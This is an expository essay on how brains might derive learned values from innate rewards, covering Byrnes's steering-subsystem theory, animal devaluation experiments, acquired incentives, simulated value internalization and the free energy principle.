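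Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's view, it is often a diving bird, and the mouse runs. Genes can attach this reaction to the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that performs largely innate calculations on signals from the eyes. They can't attach it to the visual cortex, which learns its patterns from experience, so genes don't determine which of its neurons, if any, will respond to expanding dark shapes. The cortex is still needed for patterns that the genome can't specify in advance, such as the smell of one particular tree.

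This division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added newer layers on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. He divides the brain by which parts learn, and he thinks both subsystems are ancient.

The boundary is less sharp than the names suggest, because the steering subsystem can change a little during life. Some researchers also think the cortex starts with more built-in assumptions than Byrnes supposes, such as that objects are bounded by surfaces. If he is roughly right, though, the steering subsystem can detect a small dark thing moving fast, but it has no concept of a spider and can't understand a warning about one.

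### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

People do react to such warnings, however. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the organisation Convergent Research, explained how this could work in another interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He was presenting Byrnes's theory, which has the following steps:

1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a person's body, and an innate detector responds. The detector is crude. It also responds to centipedes, and it can miss a venomous spider that sits still.
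2. The detector sets off a flinch, and with it a negative reward.
3. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the person's learned model of the world. It also receives a signal whenever a flinch occurs. Its connections change so that it comes to respond just before a flinch. This group is the predictor.
4. The concept of a spider is often active just before a flinch, so its connection to the predictor grows stronger.
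5. Someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the concept, the concept activates the predictor, and the predictor's output sets off the reaction, although the innate detector has nothing to respond to.

Suppose that the predictor adds up the weights of whichever concepts are active. After each event, every active weight changes by half of the error, which is 1 minus the prediction if there was a flinch and 0 minus the prediction if there wasn't. A person meets three spiders in a kitchen and visits the kitchen after each one without meeting another:

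| Event | Flinch | Prediction | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

After these six events, hearing the word "spider" in an office gives a prediction of 0.72, while the kitchen by itself gives 0.14. If the person flinches at any prediction above 0.5, they will flinch at the word but not at the kitchen.

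Patel asked how the brain could respond correctly to the spoken warning without any training on it. Marblestone answered that the detector receives only simple features of an image, while the predictor receives concepts, and many different experiences can activate the same concept. The connection between the word and the animal needn't involve reward. Someone who learns to predict what they will see and hear can discover that people say "spider" when a spider is around.

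This avoids Turner's obstacle because genes never have to locate the concept. They only have to build the predictor, supply it with many signals from the cortex, and connect it at known places to the flinch circuit. Training then determines which inputs matter.

It also changes what a reward function can be. In the textbook version, learning never alters the rule that assigns rewards, but here the punishment for a spoken warning depends on connections the person has learned. The regress still ends at an innate detector, because flinches train the predictor and that detector caused the first flinches.

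Marblestone writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, much like a value function. Others predict particular reactions, such as goosebumps, tears or running away. A single estimate of value could indicate that something bad was coming, but not whether the right response was to flinch, vomit or cry.

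### Keeping daydreams out of it

After the first spider in the table, the kitchen had as much weight as the spider. Later visits corrected this, but a learner might not get many chances to correct a mistake about something dangerous. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes illustrates the problem with a person who is daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their view. If the predictor learned from whatever was in mind at the time, the person would start to feel alarmed by Taylor Swift.

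Byrnes proposes that the detector also takes control of attention, turning the eyes towards the spider and replacing the daydream with thoughts about what the person sees. He also proposes that this predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, although it can respond at any time. The person then becomes wary of spiders, webs, centipedes and a certain corner of the basement. Some of these associations are loose, but they are more useful than a fear of singers.

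Attention can't guarantee the right association. Someone looking at a spider also sees the wall behind it, and only further experience can separate the two. Byrnes is fairly confident about the role of attention but less sure how the brain controls it. He suggests the chemical acetylcholine may be involved but says he doesn't know the details.

### Embarrassment in front of someone important

In a harder example, Marblestone imagined during the interview that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, was listening and thought he had described LeCun's theory badly. The idea would make Marblestone feel ashamed and want to hide. Our ancestors never encountered LeCun or podcasts, and no simple visual pattern corresponds to a scientist's disapproval.

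Marblestone suggests that the steering subsystem has crude cues for friendliness and status, and that predictors learn which concepts go with those cues. This could explain how a brain comes to mark LeCun as important, but it doesn't yet explain shame, which depends on what LeCun seems to feel about the person who made the mistake.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* tries to fill this gap by proposing that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a steering-subsystem signal that another person is there. As in the spider example, a predictor learns to anticipate this signal, so just thinking about someone can trigger it.

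The next part uses a predictor of displeasure that has learned only from the person's own displeasure. Its inputs are the cortex's representations of feelings, which normally match the state of the person's own body. Byrnes proposes that when the "another person" signal comes on, attention to one's own body lapses for a fraction of a second, and the representations then settle on whatever best fits the rest of the thought. If the thought is of LeCun looking annoyed, they represent annoyance, and the predictor responds as it would to the person's own annoyance. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he warns that it may be only a learned association between a person and a feeling.

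The steering subsystem now has two signals that it can use. One indicates that the thought is about another person, and the other indicates displeasure. When both are on, a circuit can treat the displeasure as someone else's. Byrnes suggests that it produces a reward or punishment that depends on two further things: whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and how much seems to be at stake. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be:

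reward = stakes × friendliness × pleasure

Suppose stakes range from 0 to 1, and friendliness and pleasure range from −1 to 1. A neighbour and a boss are equally friendly, at 0.5, and equally displeased, at −0.8, but the stakes are 0.2 for the neighbour and 0.9 for the boss. Multiplying the three values gives rewards of −0.08 and −0.36. If the boss were an enemy, with a friendliness of −0.5, the same displeasure would give a reward of +0.36, which is schadenfreude. The real relationship is probably messier, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

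This explains why people might want their friends to be happy. To explain why they also want to be liked, Byrnes points to timing. The detectors respond especially strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact, or who walks up and says "hey", is usually thinking about the other person. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is likely to be about oneself, so people mostly learn to want to be the cause of that pleasure.

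If this is right, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. The steering subsystem has its own signals for pain and arousal, so it can use a prediction of either one. But it has no signal for a saxophone, so it can't use the information that someone else is looking at one. LeCun's knowledge of the mistake would matter only because Marblestone imagines LeCun's annoyance.

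Some people react weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact. Byrnes's theory also predicts that they care more about being admired, relative to how much compassion they feel, than people who react to both. This might apply to extraverts and thrill-seekers, but Byrnes hasn't checked and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

### Evidence from mice, goslings and songbirds

The first step has the best support. Mice run from expanding dark shapes, and newborn babies pay particular attention to faces before they have had much chance to learn what a face is. The location of these detectors is less certain. Byrnes says that a structure next to the superior colliculus might do some or all of the detecting, and he distrusts the methods of some studies on the subject.

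Spiders may not be the best example. A comment on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* describes a move in psychology from the idea of a built-in fear of spiders and snakes to the view that people innately tend to notice such shapes, which makes them more likely to learn to fear them. The shift of attention would then be innate, and the fear would have to come from something else that happened at the time.

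Studies of the hypothalamus suggest that small groups of cells control particular drives. Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on a circuit in mice that makes isolation unpleasant and increases socialising when the mice meet again. David Anderson's laboratory found a different circuit that controls mating. Researchers have also found circuits for laughter in rats by tickling them. These findings show that social drives can have specific innate circuits. But a mouse can sense touch and isolation fairly directly, so the findings don't show that such circuits can respond to anything like a scientist's reputation.

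Imprinting is a simple case of a crude cue leading to specific learning. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a person, a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that an innate detector for roughly mother-like things trains a predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning and the gosling gets a reward for staying near whatever the predictor responds to.

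Imprinting on boots and boxes is what we would expect if the cue were crude. But Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether his sketch is correct, and other mechanisms could produce the same mistakes. Turner also points out that a gosling can see its mother, so imprinting isn't a case of genes specifying an abstract concept.

Simple innate cues can also lead, through several steps of learning, to something less visible, such as where a person is looking. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model of infant vision that starts with an innate cue for one object making another move. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like. With the help of an innate face detector, it can then learn to tell where someone is looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at hands. This shows that the method can work, but not that babies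 use it.

Songbirds provide the strongest evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. Genes couldn't have specified a particular tutor's song, so the standard for judging each note must be partly in the bird's memory. Marblestone sees this as an example of something like a Thought Assessor. The two are only partly alike, because the bird compares a sound with a memory, while Byrnes's predictors predict innate reactions.

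Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This fits the idea of many predictors, each with its own training signal.

There is much less evidence for the account of embarrassment. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, since a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that the neurons he proposes for friend and enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". He doesn't know where the "another person" signal is either, but he suggests looking for it by finding the cells that detect faces and testing the places they connect to. He says he is most confident about the detectors and predictors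 and least confident about the specific social drives. Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, told Patel that it was "very speculative".

Byrnes argues partly by elimination, saying that if the rest of his model is right, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This argument is weak because it depends on the rest of the model and on his having thought of every alternative. Commenters on Turner's essay proposed a related mechanism that works through the body. Animals had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and these circuits change the state of the body. A cortex that learns to predict bodily states will therefore connect its concepts to the old circuits. For example, the thought of an armed stranger can set off a bodily fear response. Turner found this plausible as part of the story but asked for evidence that it extends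 to abstract concepts.

### Can the predictor keep what it has learned?

People hear about spiders far more often than spiders run at them. If the predictor treated each harmless mention as an example without a flinch, the same training that connected the word to the flinch would quickly undo the connection. The weight of 0.72 in the earlier example would fall to 0.36 after one mention and 0.18 after two.

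Byrnes describes two ways to avoid this problem. Under the rule about attention, the predictor learns only from what the person is looking at, so it won't learn from conversation. The steering subsystem also sometimes accepts the prediction and produces the reaction, which then serves as the training signal. A prediction of 0.72 therefore gets a training signal of 0.72, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change.

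With the second solution alone, a mistaken fear would confirm itself forever, so the steering subsystem must sometimes override the predictor. Byrnes describes a small child who is afraid of an unfamiliar adult. The adult stays and plays, nothing bad happens, and eventually other circuits signal that it is safe to relax. This corrects the predictor, and on the next visit the child is pleased to see the adult. How long a fear lasts would depend on when the brain stops accepting the predictor's output and starts correcting it.

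The same objection seems to have affected Byrnes's account of empathy. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he explains that seeing a man get punched in the stomach activates some of the same neurons as getting punched oneself, so a predictor of cringing should respond to both, though more weakly to the sight. But if the predictor learned constantly, it would soon distinguish the two cases, because watching a punch doesn't hurt. In the later account, the predictor learns about feelings only when the person is attending to their own body, so watching other people can't remove the empathy.

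Switching off learning also causes problems. A comment on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that loved ones change. A parent's predictor for "my child" might begin with the features of a baby, and it has to keep learning as the child grows. The cortex also changes, so the neurons that represent a friend today may represent the friend less well in a few years. A predictor that stopped learning would gradually lose accuracy. This may not matter for a gosling, which follows its mother only early in life, but a human friendship can last for decades. The predictor has to learn enough to follow these changes without learning that most mentions of a spider are harmless.

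### Is the wish to be liked innate at all?

Sutskever's puzzle assumes that people are born with social desires. If they instead learn to value approval, as the mouse learned to value the sound before the cheese, genes don't need to attach reward to social standing. Approval often comes with food and comfort for a small child, and with money and help for an adult.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think that the wish to be liked is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. Byrnes also believes that the wish exists in every culture. These reasons aren't decisive. Children who learned from their parents to value approval could keep wanting it for a while without any benefit, and they could come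 to want it from famous people as well as useful ones. Approval is also useful in every culture, so people everywhere could learn to want it.

Byrnes's best reason is that people differ so much in how strongly they want to be liked. Some psychopaths seem hardly to want it at all. He compares this with pain and hunger, to which some people are much more sensitive than others. Useful learned habits, such as scratching an itch with the fingernails, tend instead to be nearly universal. But people might also differ in how readily they learn from approval, so the variation isn't proof.

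Inherited differences in values wouldn't prove that genes encode values either. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise views like Turner's. But genes could influence a person's values without encoding any of them, for example by making eye contact more exciting. Byrnes tends to explain differences in personality by the strength of innate drives.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the related claim that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for social rules. She argues that the evidence better supports an account based on cultural evolution. Byrnes's theory is partly compatible with her account, because his proposed drives contain no particular rules.

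A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a desire for approval can't explain why people began punishing harmless offences, such as unfashionable clothes, because punishment wins approval only if others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that the anger could begin with ordinary conflicts in which people get in each other's way, such as when one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi. People learn from many such conflicts that anger shows what someone cares about. They can then get angry at an offender to show someone they admire that they share that person's tastes. In this explanation, people learn much of what makes them enforce a norm.

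A simpler theory than Byrnes's would need only an innate reward for seeing a smiling face turned towards oneself, which genes could attach to a visual detector. Ordinary value learning could then extend the reward to praise, good grades and applause. The two theories make different predictions about letters of praise from an admired stranger whom the recipient will never meet. If praise has value only because it predicts smiles or other benefits, such letters should lose their appeal when no benefits ever follow. In Byrnes's theory, they could remain rewarding for as long as the recipient can imagine the stranger's pleasure.

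## Can a learner acquire new ends of its own?

If a letter of praise keeps its appeal even when no benefit ever follows, the reason might be an innate social drive. The letter might also be an acquired incentive, something neutral at first that a person has come to want for its own sake. People want many things that evolution never rewarded, such as completing a stamp collection or proving a theorem. If experience can turn neutral things into new ends, people can care about a great deal even with few innate rewards.

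### Means, ends and a bar of chocolate

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes someone in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with a probability of 0.9. That person's reward function assigns 10 to the chocolate and 0 to opening the fridge. Opening the fridge is therefore worth 9, but only because of the chocolate. An end is an outcome that the reward function itself assigns a nonzero value. A pure means is assigned zero and is worth pursuing only because it leads to an end. Some outcomes are both means and ends, such as running for someone who enjoys it and also does it to stay healthy.

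Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it can refer either to what someone is trying to do or to what they care about. A volunteer in a psychology experiment may have the goal of reading words aloud while ignoring the ink colour, but care only about impressing the experimenter.

Someone who wants money for its own sake and someone who wants it to buy food will both work for it, so watching them work doesn't tell us why they want it. A better test is to make the food worthless and see whether they keep working. Similarly, if chocolate starts to make someone ill, they should stop opening the fridge to get it, unless they have come to like opening the fridge for its own sake. Psychologists call this a devaluation test. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Adams and Dickinson used it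 in 1981 on rats that pressed a lever for food.

The test works only if the animal knows that the food has lost its value. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They had eaten this food only when hungry and hadn't learned that it was worth less to them when they were full. Once the lever delivered food again, the full rats soon stopped pressing.

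### Working for a sign of spoiled sugar

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues applied the test to a cue in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (2005). Their rats first saw a cue that came before sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They still pressed it, though they would have had no reason to if they wanted the cue only because it led to sugar water.

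*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar experiment with 11 rats. Over two to three weeks of training, the rats learned that a 30-second cue came with three flavoured sugar pellets and that a control cue came with nothing. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and were injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. After two or three of these sessions, they refused the pellets. The other group had the same pellets and injections, but on different days, and kept eating the pellets.

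For the test, the researchers took away the food cup and gave each rat a lever and a chain. One produced the sugar cue for one second, and the other produced the control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the sugar cue. If they had no real preference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.043). Devaluing the pellets had no detectable effect (p > 0.62), and rats that wouldn't eat them still learned a new action to get the sugar cue.

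The experiment used so few rats that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of devaluation. But Burke and colleagues repeated it with 24 rats, half of which had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict. The undamaged rats again worked for the cue whether or not the pellets had made them ill, and their preference for it grew over the three days. The damaged rats showed no preference, although they had learned as well as the others that the cue meant food.

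A third laboratory got a less clear result. Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, paired three seconds of darkness with food. They then devalued the food for some of a group of 27 rats, and gave some of the rats amphetamine before the test. The rats greatly preferred a lever that turned off the lights to one that did nothing. The effect of devaluation was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but it may still have been real. These rats had also pressed a lever for food at the start of the experiment, so pressing wasn't a new action for them.

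### A new end or an old estimate?

In Rigoli's terms, the cue had become an end. But the update rule that explained the mouse and the cheese predicts the same behaviour without any new reward. Under that rule, the value of a cue changes only when the cue appears. The rats got sick in their home cages with no cue present, so the cue's value did not change. When a press produced the cue, some of that value passed to the lever.

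Suppose the cue has a value of 0.875 when the sugar goes bad, each update closes half of the gap, and there is no discounting. Each press now produces the cue and then nothing. The table compares a learner for which 0.875 is a learned estimate with one for which it is a permanent part of the reward function:

| Press | Value of the cue afterwards, if an estimate | Value of the lever afterwards, if the cue has an estimate | Value of the lever afterwards, if the cue is a permanent reward |
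|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

One press isn't enough to tell the two learners apart, because both have acquired a new action for the sake of a cue that leads to nothing. Only a longer test can distinguish them, since the first learner eventually stops pressing and the second never does.

Real animals look more like the first learner, though they are much slower. Rigoli cites older research in which animals gradually stopped working for a cue when nothing followed it. Gerdjikov and colleagues spent four days testing rats whose food was still good, and the rats preferred the lever that produced darkness every day. An animal that stops working for a cue may still value it. Animals that have stopped reacting to a cue in one cage often start again in another, but nobody has established whether they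 would also start working for it again.

Rigoli argues that the cue's stored value enters the reward function when the animal makes a decision. While planning, the animal treats this value just as it treats the value attached to food. He considers the objection that, by definition, stored estimates can't be part of a reward function, and replies that this definition would rule out learned reward functions from the start. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement partly about words. The rats acquired a new end if a reward function is whatever an animal currently plans by, but not if it is the standard that corrects everything else and is never itself corrected, because later outcomes could still correct the cue's value.

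Stored values can't fully explain why rats work for a cue, because rats also know what particular cues lead to. Burke and colleagues showed this by first training rats with a light that came before one flavour of pellet. They then added a sound to the light and switched to another flavour that the rats liked equally well. The light already predicted how good the food would be, so the sound added only information about the new flavour. The rats worked as hard for this sound as for an ordinary cue. In a related study by the same group, normal rats completely stopped working for such a sound once the pellets were made worthless, so they had wanted it only as a means to the pellets.

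That result also helps answer the worry that rats that got sick at home might still expect good sugar in the test chamber. *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) reports that where devaluation took place affected whether it reduced rats' attraction to a lever that signalled food. But if the related study also devalued the pellets at home, rats that expected good pellets in the test chamber should have kept working for the flavour sound too.

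Knowledge can even reverse a cue's value without any new experience of it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, recounts a study in which rats got a spray of very salty water, which they hated, when a stick popped out. After an injection that made them crave salt, they ran to the stick and gnawed it, although it had never brought them anything they liked. If they had estimated the stick's value only from past rewards, they would have stayed away.

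Rats that press for food respond to its devaluation after short training but ignore it after long training. Rigoli points out that nobody knows whether the same is true of pressing for a cue. In *Amount of training and cue-evoked taste-reactivity responding in reinforcer devaluation*, Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal (2008) compared a sound paired with sugar 16 times to one paired with it 112 times. But they measured the taste reactions the sounds evoked, not whether the rats would work to hear them.

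### Further from the food

Value can pass from one cue to another, as it did from the mouse's sound to the light before it. In experiments that Robert Rescorla reported in 1980, animals learned that a visual cue signaled food and then, with no food given, that a tone signaled the visual cue. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone. Similarly, rats learned that one cue signaled an electric shock and that a second cue signaled the first. Showing them the first cue repeatedly without a shock removed their fear of it, but they still feared the second.

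So the animals' reactions to the cue further from the food depended less on the food's value. The animals had learned that the visual cue led to food, and could use this when the food lost its value. The tone had never led to food, so they could rely only on its stored value, which hadn't changed. Rigoli concludes that the visual cue was partly a means and partly an end, while the tone was purely an end. The evidence is limited because the researchers measured automatic reactions to the tone. Nobody has checked whether an animal will work for such a tone after the food is devalued.

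Animals can learn to dislike a cue, as well as to like one, because of what it predicts. Rats avoid a lever that produces a cue for shocks, and they prefer options that produce a cue for safety. Pigeons preferred an option that showed only a signal for food to one that also showed a signal for no food. These cues may still be means rather than ends, since research on safety signals hasn't ruled out that the animals want only what the signal predicts.

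Chains could explain how people come to value things that have little to do with food or pain, such as money and praise. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought money and praise were so powerful because they come with many kinds of innate reward, but experiments have given this idea only modest support. In an earlier model, Rigoli proposed that a thing's value depends instead on how many different situations it leads to reward in, so a person who shops in several towns would value money more than one who always uses the same market. This proposal still needs a systematic test.

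Neither proposal explains how someone could come to value an abstraction. Rigoli imagines a person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The brain might look for what these have in common, settle on "respecting tradition", and make that a new end. He calls this speculative. The brain would also need an inductive bias to settle on that end, because "pleasing my family" fits the same three examples. The two ends would lead to different actions only when the family wanted something untraditional.

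Rigoli suggests that evolution lets animals treat means as ends because it saves effort. Nobody can plan a chess game to its last move, and hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. A person who treats money as good in itself doesn't have to work out each time what it will buy. The drawback of not checking is that people still want an acquired end when it no longer helps, whereas a planner drops a subgoal as soon as it stops being useful.

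### Wanting what other people want

In all of these examples, the new incentive came with something the animal already liked or disliked, or with a sign of it. Rigoli proposes a second process, which he calls imitative incentive learning, in which someone works out what another person is trying to get and starts to want it too, even if no reward follows.

Much of the apparent evidence that learners acquire new ends has a simpler explanation. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched an adult attack a doll and were later more aggressive towards it themselves, though nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli considers two common theories of such imitation, that people copy movements automatically and that they imitate to bond with the person they are copying. He thinks neither fits cases in which people imitate when alone and find their own way to the same result.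 The children might have adopted the adult's wish to damage the doll, but they might also have already liked hitting things and learned from the adult that they could hit this doll.

Rigoli goes through several later experiments and finds a gap in nearly all of them:

- In a study of "goal contagion", people who read about someone trying to earn money pursued money more in a later task, but only if they already cared about it. The story seems to have activated an old incentive without creating one.
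- Volunteers chose between small early payments and larger late ones, first for themselves and then on behalf of a partner, who told them after each choice what the partner would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. The partner's approval could have acted as an ordinary reward.
- In a 2020 study, people watched somebody choose between two symbols without seeing the result, and then tended to favour that symbol. The symbols paid money, so the observers may just have inferred that this one paid better.

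The best evidence comes from an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) with children aged three to five. The children received a plastic disc for each correct answer on a task, but the discs didn't improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but couldn't see what those children did to get them. Afterwards, the discs improved the first group's performance on a new task. The discs had never led to anything else, and the children had done nothing during the observation that anyone could reward. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end.

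That conclusion may be premature. Young children often want what their peers have, and a disc could have been a means of fitting in. Rigoli takes this social explanation seriously for other kinds of imitation. A version of the devaluation test would help, for example by checking whether children still work for discs after the other children have lost interest in them. Rigoli also lists basic open questions, such as whether the effect fades without repeated observation and whether people more readily copy the ends of those who resemble them.

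### A caregiver who leaves

Parents reward children for sharing or working hard, but they aren't always there. If approval were children's only reason to share, they should stop when nobody is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated this problem and a possible solution.

The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares that has one green square and three obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. In the first phase, a caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. A trip of four steps then earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, ignoring discounting. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and the same trip earns −0.18, so the learner does best by staying put. An ordinary reinforcement learner unlearned the task, and its performance quickly fell to zero.

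The second learner had an extra network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. Its total reward was:

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the extra network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so Rᵢ replaces Rₛ when the caregiver leaves. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

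Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tested whether the learner had acquired more than a habit. They trained learners in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and put the learners in grids with five. Learners that could only use their old policy coped with some of these. Learners with the internal reward could keep practising in the new grids and did significantly better, about as well as learners that still received the real caregiver's reward. The extra network's task was easier than the policy's, because it only had to recognise an action that would please the caregiver, while a policy has to produce the right sequence of turns and steps.

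In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the square, so the learner had to pick up the boulder and move it out of the way. The learner internalised this reward for helping as well.

These results show that the mechanism can work in a very small world, but not whether children use it. The learner also began with an innate reward, because the formula includes the caregiver's approval as a reward from the first round. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a learner needs some innate motivation and machinery to acquire values. The internal reward lasted because the extra network trained only on rewards from when the caregiver was present. If it had kept training afterward, with the caregiver's silence treated as a reward of zero, it would have unlearned the value of the green square too.

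### Does acquiring a goal require a goal?

Once the caregiver has gone, the learner's reward comes entirely from the learned prediction, apart from the penalty for moving. According to the goal-based view, people in general are like this, and their reward is achieving the goals they have acquired. De Font-Reaulx attributes the view to Juechems and Summerfield (2019) and to Molinaro and Collins (2023). It fits how people usually explain one another's behavior. For example, they might say that a mathematician works late because she wants to prove a theorem and believes she is close. On this view, the proof itself is her reward.

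De Font-Reaulx objects that this leaves the goals unexplained. Acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target to optimise, but the goals were supposed to be that target. This is Batali and Grundy's regress applied to goals.

The objection shows that acquired goals can't be the original source of reward. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people have such goals, because some ways of acquiring a goal don't involve optimising anything. When an animal comes to value a tone because a light follows it, the animal doesn't first judge that liking the tone would be an improvement. A child who starts to want discs because other children get them needn't make such a judgement either. A rule such as "want what the people around you want" would have to be built in, but like Hebb's rule, it changes the learner without evaluating the result, so it would pass on a taste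 for cigarettes as easily as a taste for reading.

People do sometimes seem to evaluate their ends, however. A student may give up her ambition to be a lawyer because it is making her miserable, which suggests that she is judging it by some other standard. De Font-Reaulx thinks the mind has one such standard, which he calls "basic value". But the student might only be weighing her ambition against other ends, such as sleep and friends, with no higher standard for judging them all.

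His other objection is that acquired goals are poorly suited to serve as rewards. Calories give a learner a simple signal several times a day. A mathematician may prove an important theorem once in ten years, and a learner with no other reward would have as little feedback to learn from as an animal rewarded only for births. Defenders of the goal-based view therefore have to explain where more frequent signals come from. Songbirds get one for every note of a learned song, which suggests that an acquired goal can provide them.

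A defender of acquired ends can accept that every such end began with something innate but deny that it must keep depending on that innate source. The regress argument concerns only how a standard was acquired, not what maintains it afterwards. In the examples so far, dependence on the innate reward varies widely. The mouse's sound loses its value when the cheese stops. The rats' cue kept its value for at least some days without the sugar. The gosling's attachment to a boot, if Byrnes is right, lasts because the predictor behind it has stopped learning. An end like the gosling's works much like a built-in evaluator for later learning, though it wasn't there at the start.

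Human values may become partly independent of the rewards that produced them. Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them, as we would expect if acquired ends no longer depended on those rewards. But most adults also go on living among people who approve of those values, and continued approval would also preserve them. Values do sometimes shift after a radical change in someone's life, so they may still depend partly on reward.

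An end that no longer depends on a caregiver's praise keeps whatever mistakes it contained when it became independent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the extra network on a twelfth of the usual data before removing the caregiver. The learner's internal reward then rose while it reached the green square less and less often, because it had found loops of movement that the badly trained network scored highly. With the caregiver gone, the learner had no signal that anything was wrong. A returning caregiver could have corrected it, but the learner that still depended on such correction forgot the green square when the praise stopped.

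## Can one general objective, such as prediction or curiosity, replace specific built-in rewards?

A caregiver's praise could create new ends only because the learner already found praise rewarding. But perhaps the learner's built-in evaluator could be a general rule, such as "avoid surprises" or "keep your options open", with no reference to praise, sugar or any other particular thing in the world. Food and friends would then matter only because they help the learner follow the rule. One short rule would provide the built-in evaluator that the regress argument requires, and evolution wouldn't have to attach rewards to things that no sense organ detects.

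### Avoiding surprise in a dark room

In information theory, the surprise of an observation has the same formula as a language model's loss on a word:

surprise = −ln p(o | m)

Here o is the observation and m is the model the agent uses to make predictions. An observation that the model was certain of has a surprise of 0. According to the free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things keep their average surprise low. They usually can't calculate surprise exactly, so they reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate. They can do this by changing the model to fit their observations or by acting to bring about the observations it predicts.

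A dark room seems ideal for an agent whose only objective is to minimize surprise. Suppose the agent can stand in a street, where it sees one of four equally likely things at each moment, or in a dark room, where it sees nothing. Its surprise in the street averages ln 4, or about 1.39, however well it knows the street. In the room, its surprise falls to zero once it expects darkness, so it should stay there even though it will starve.

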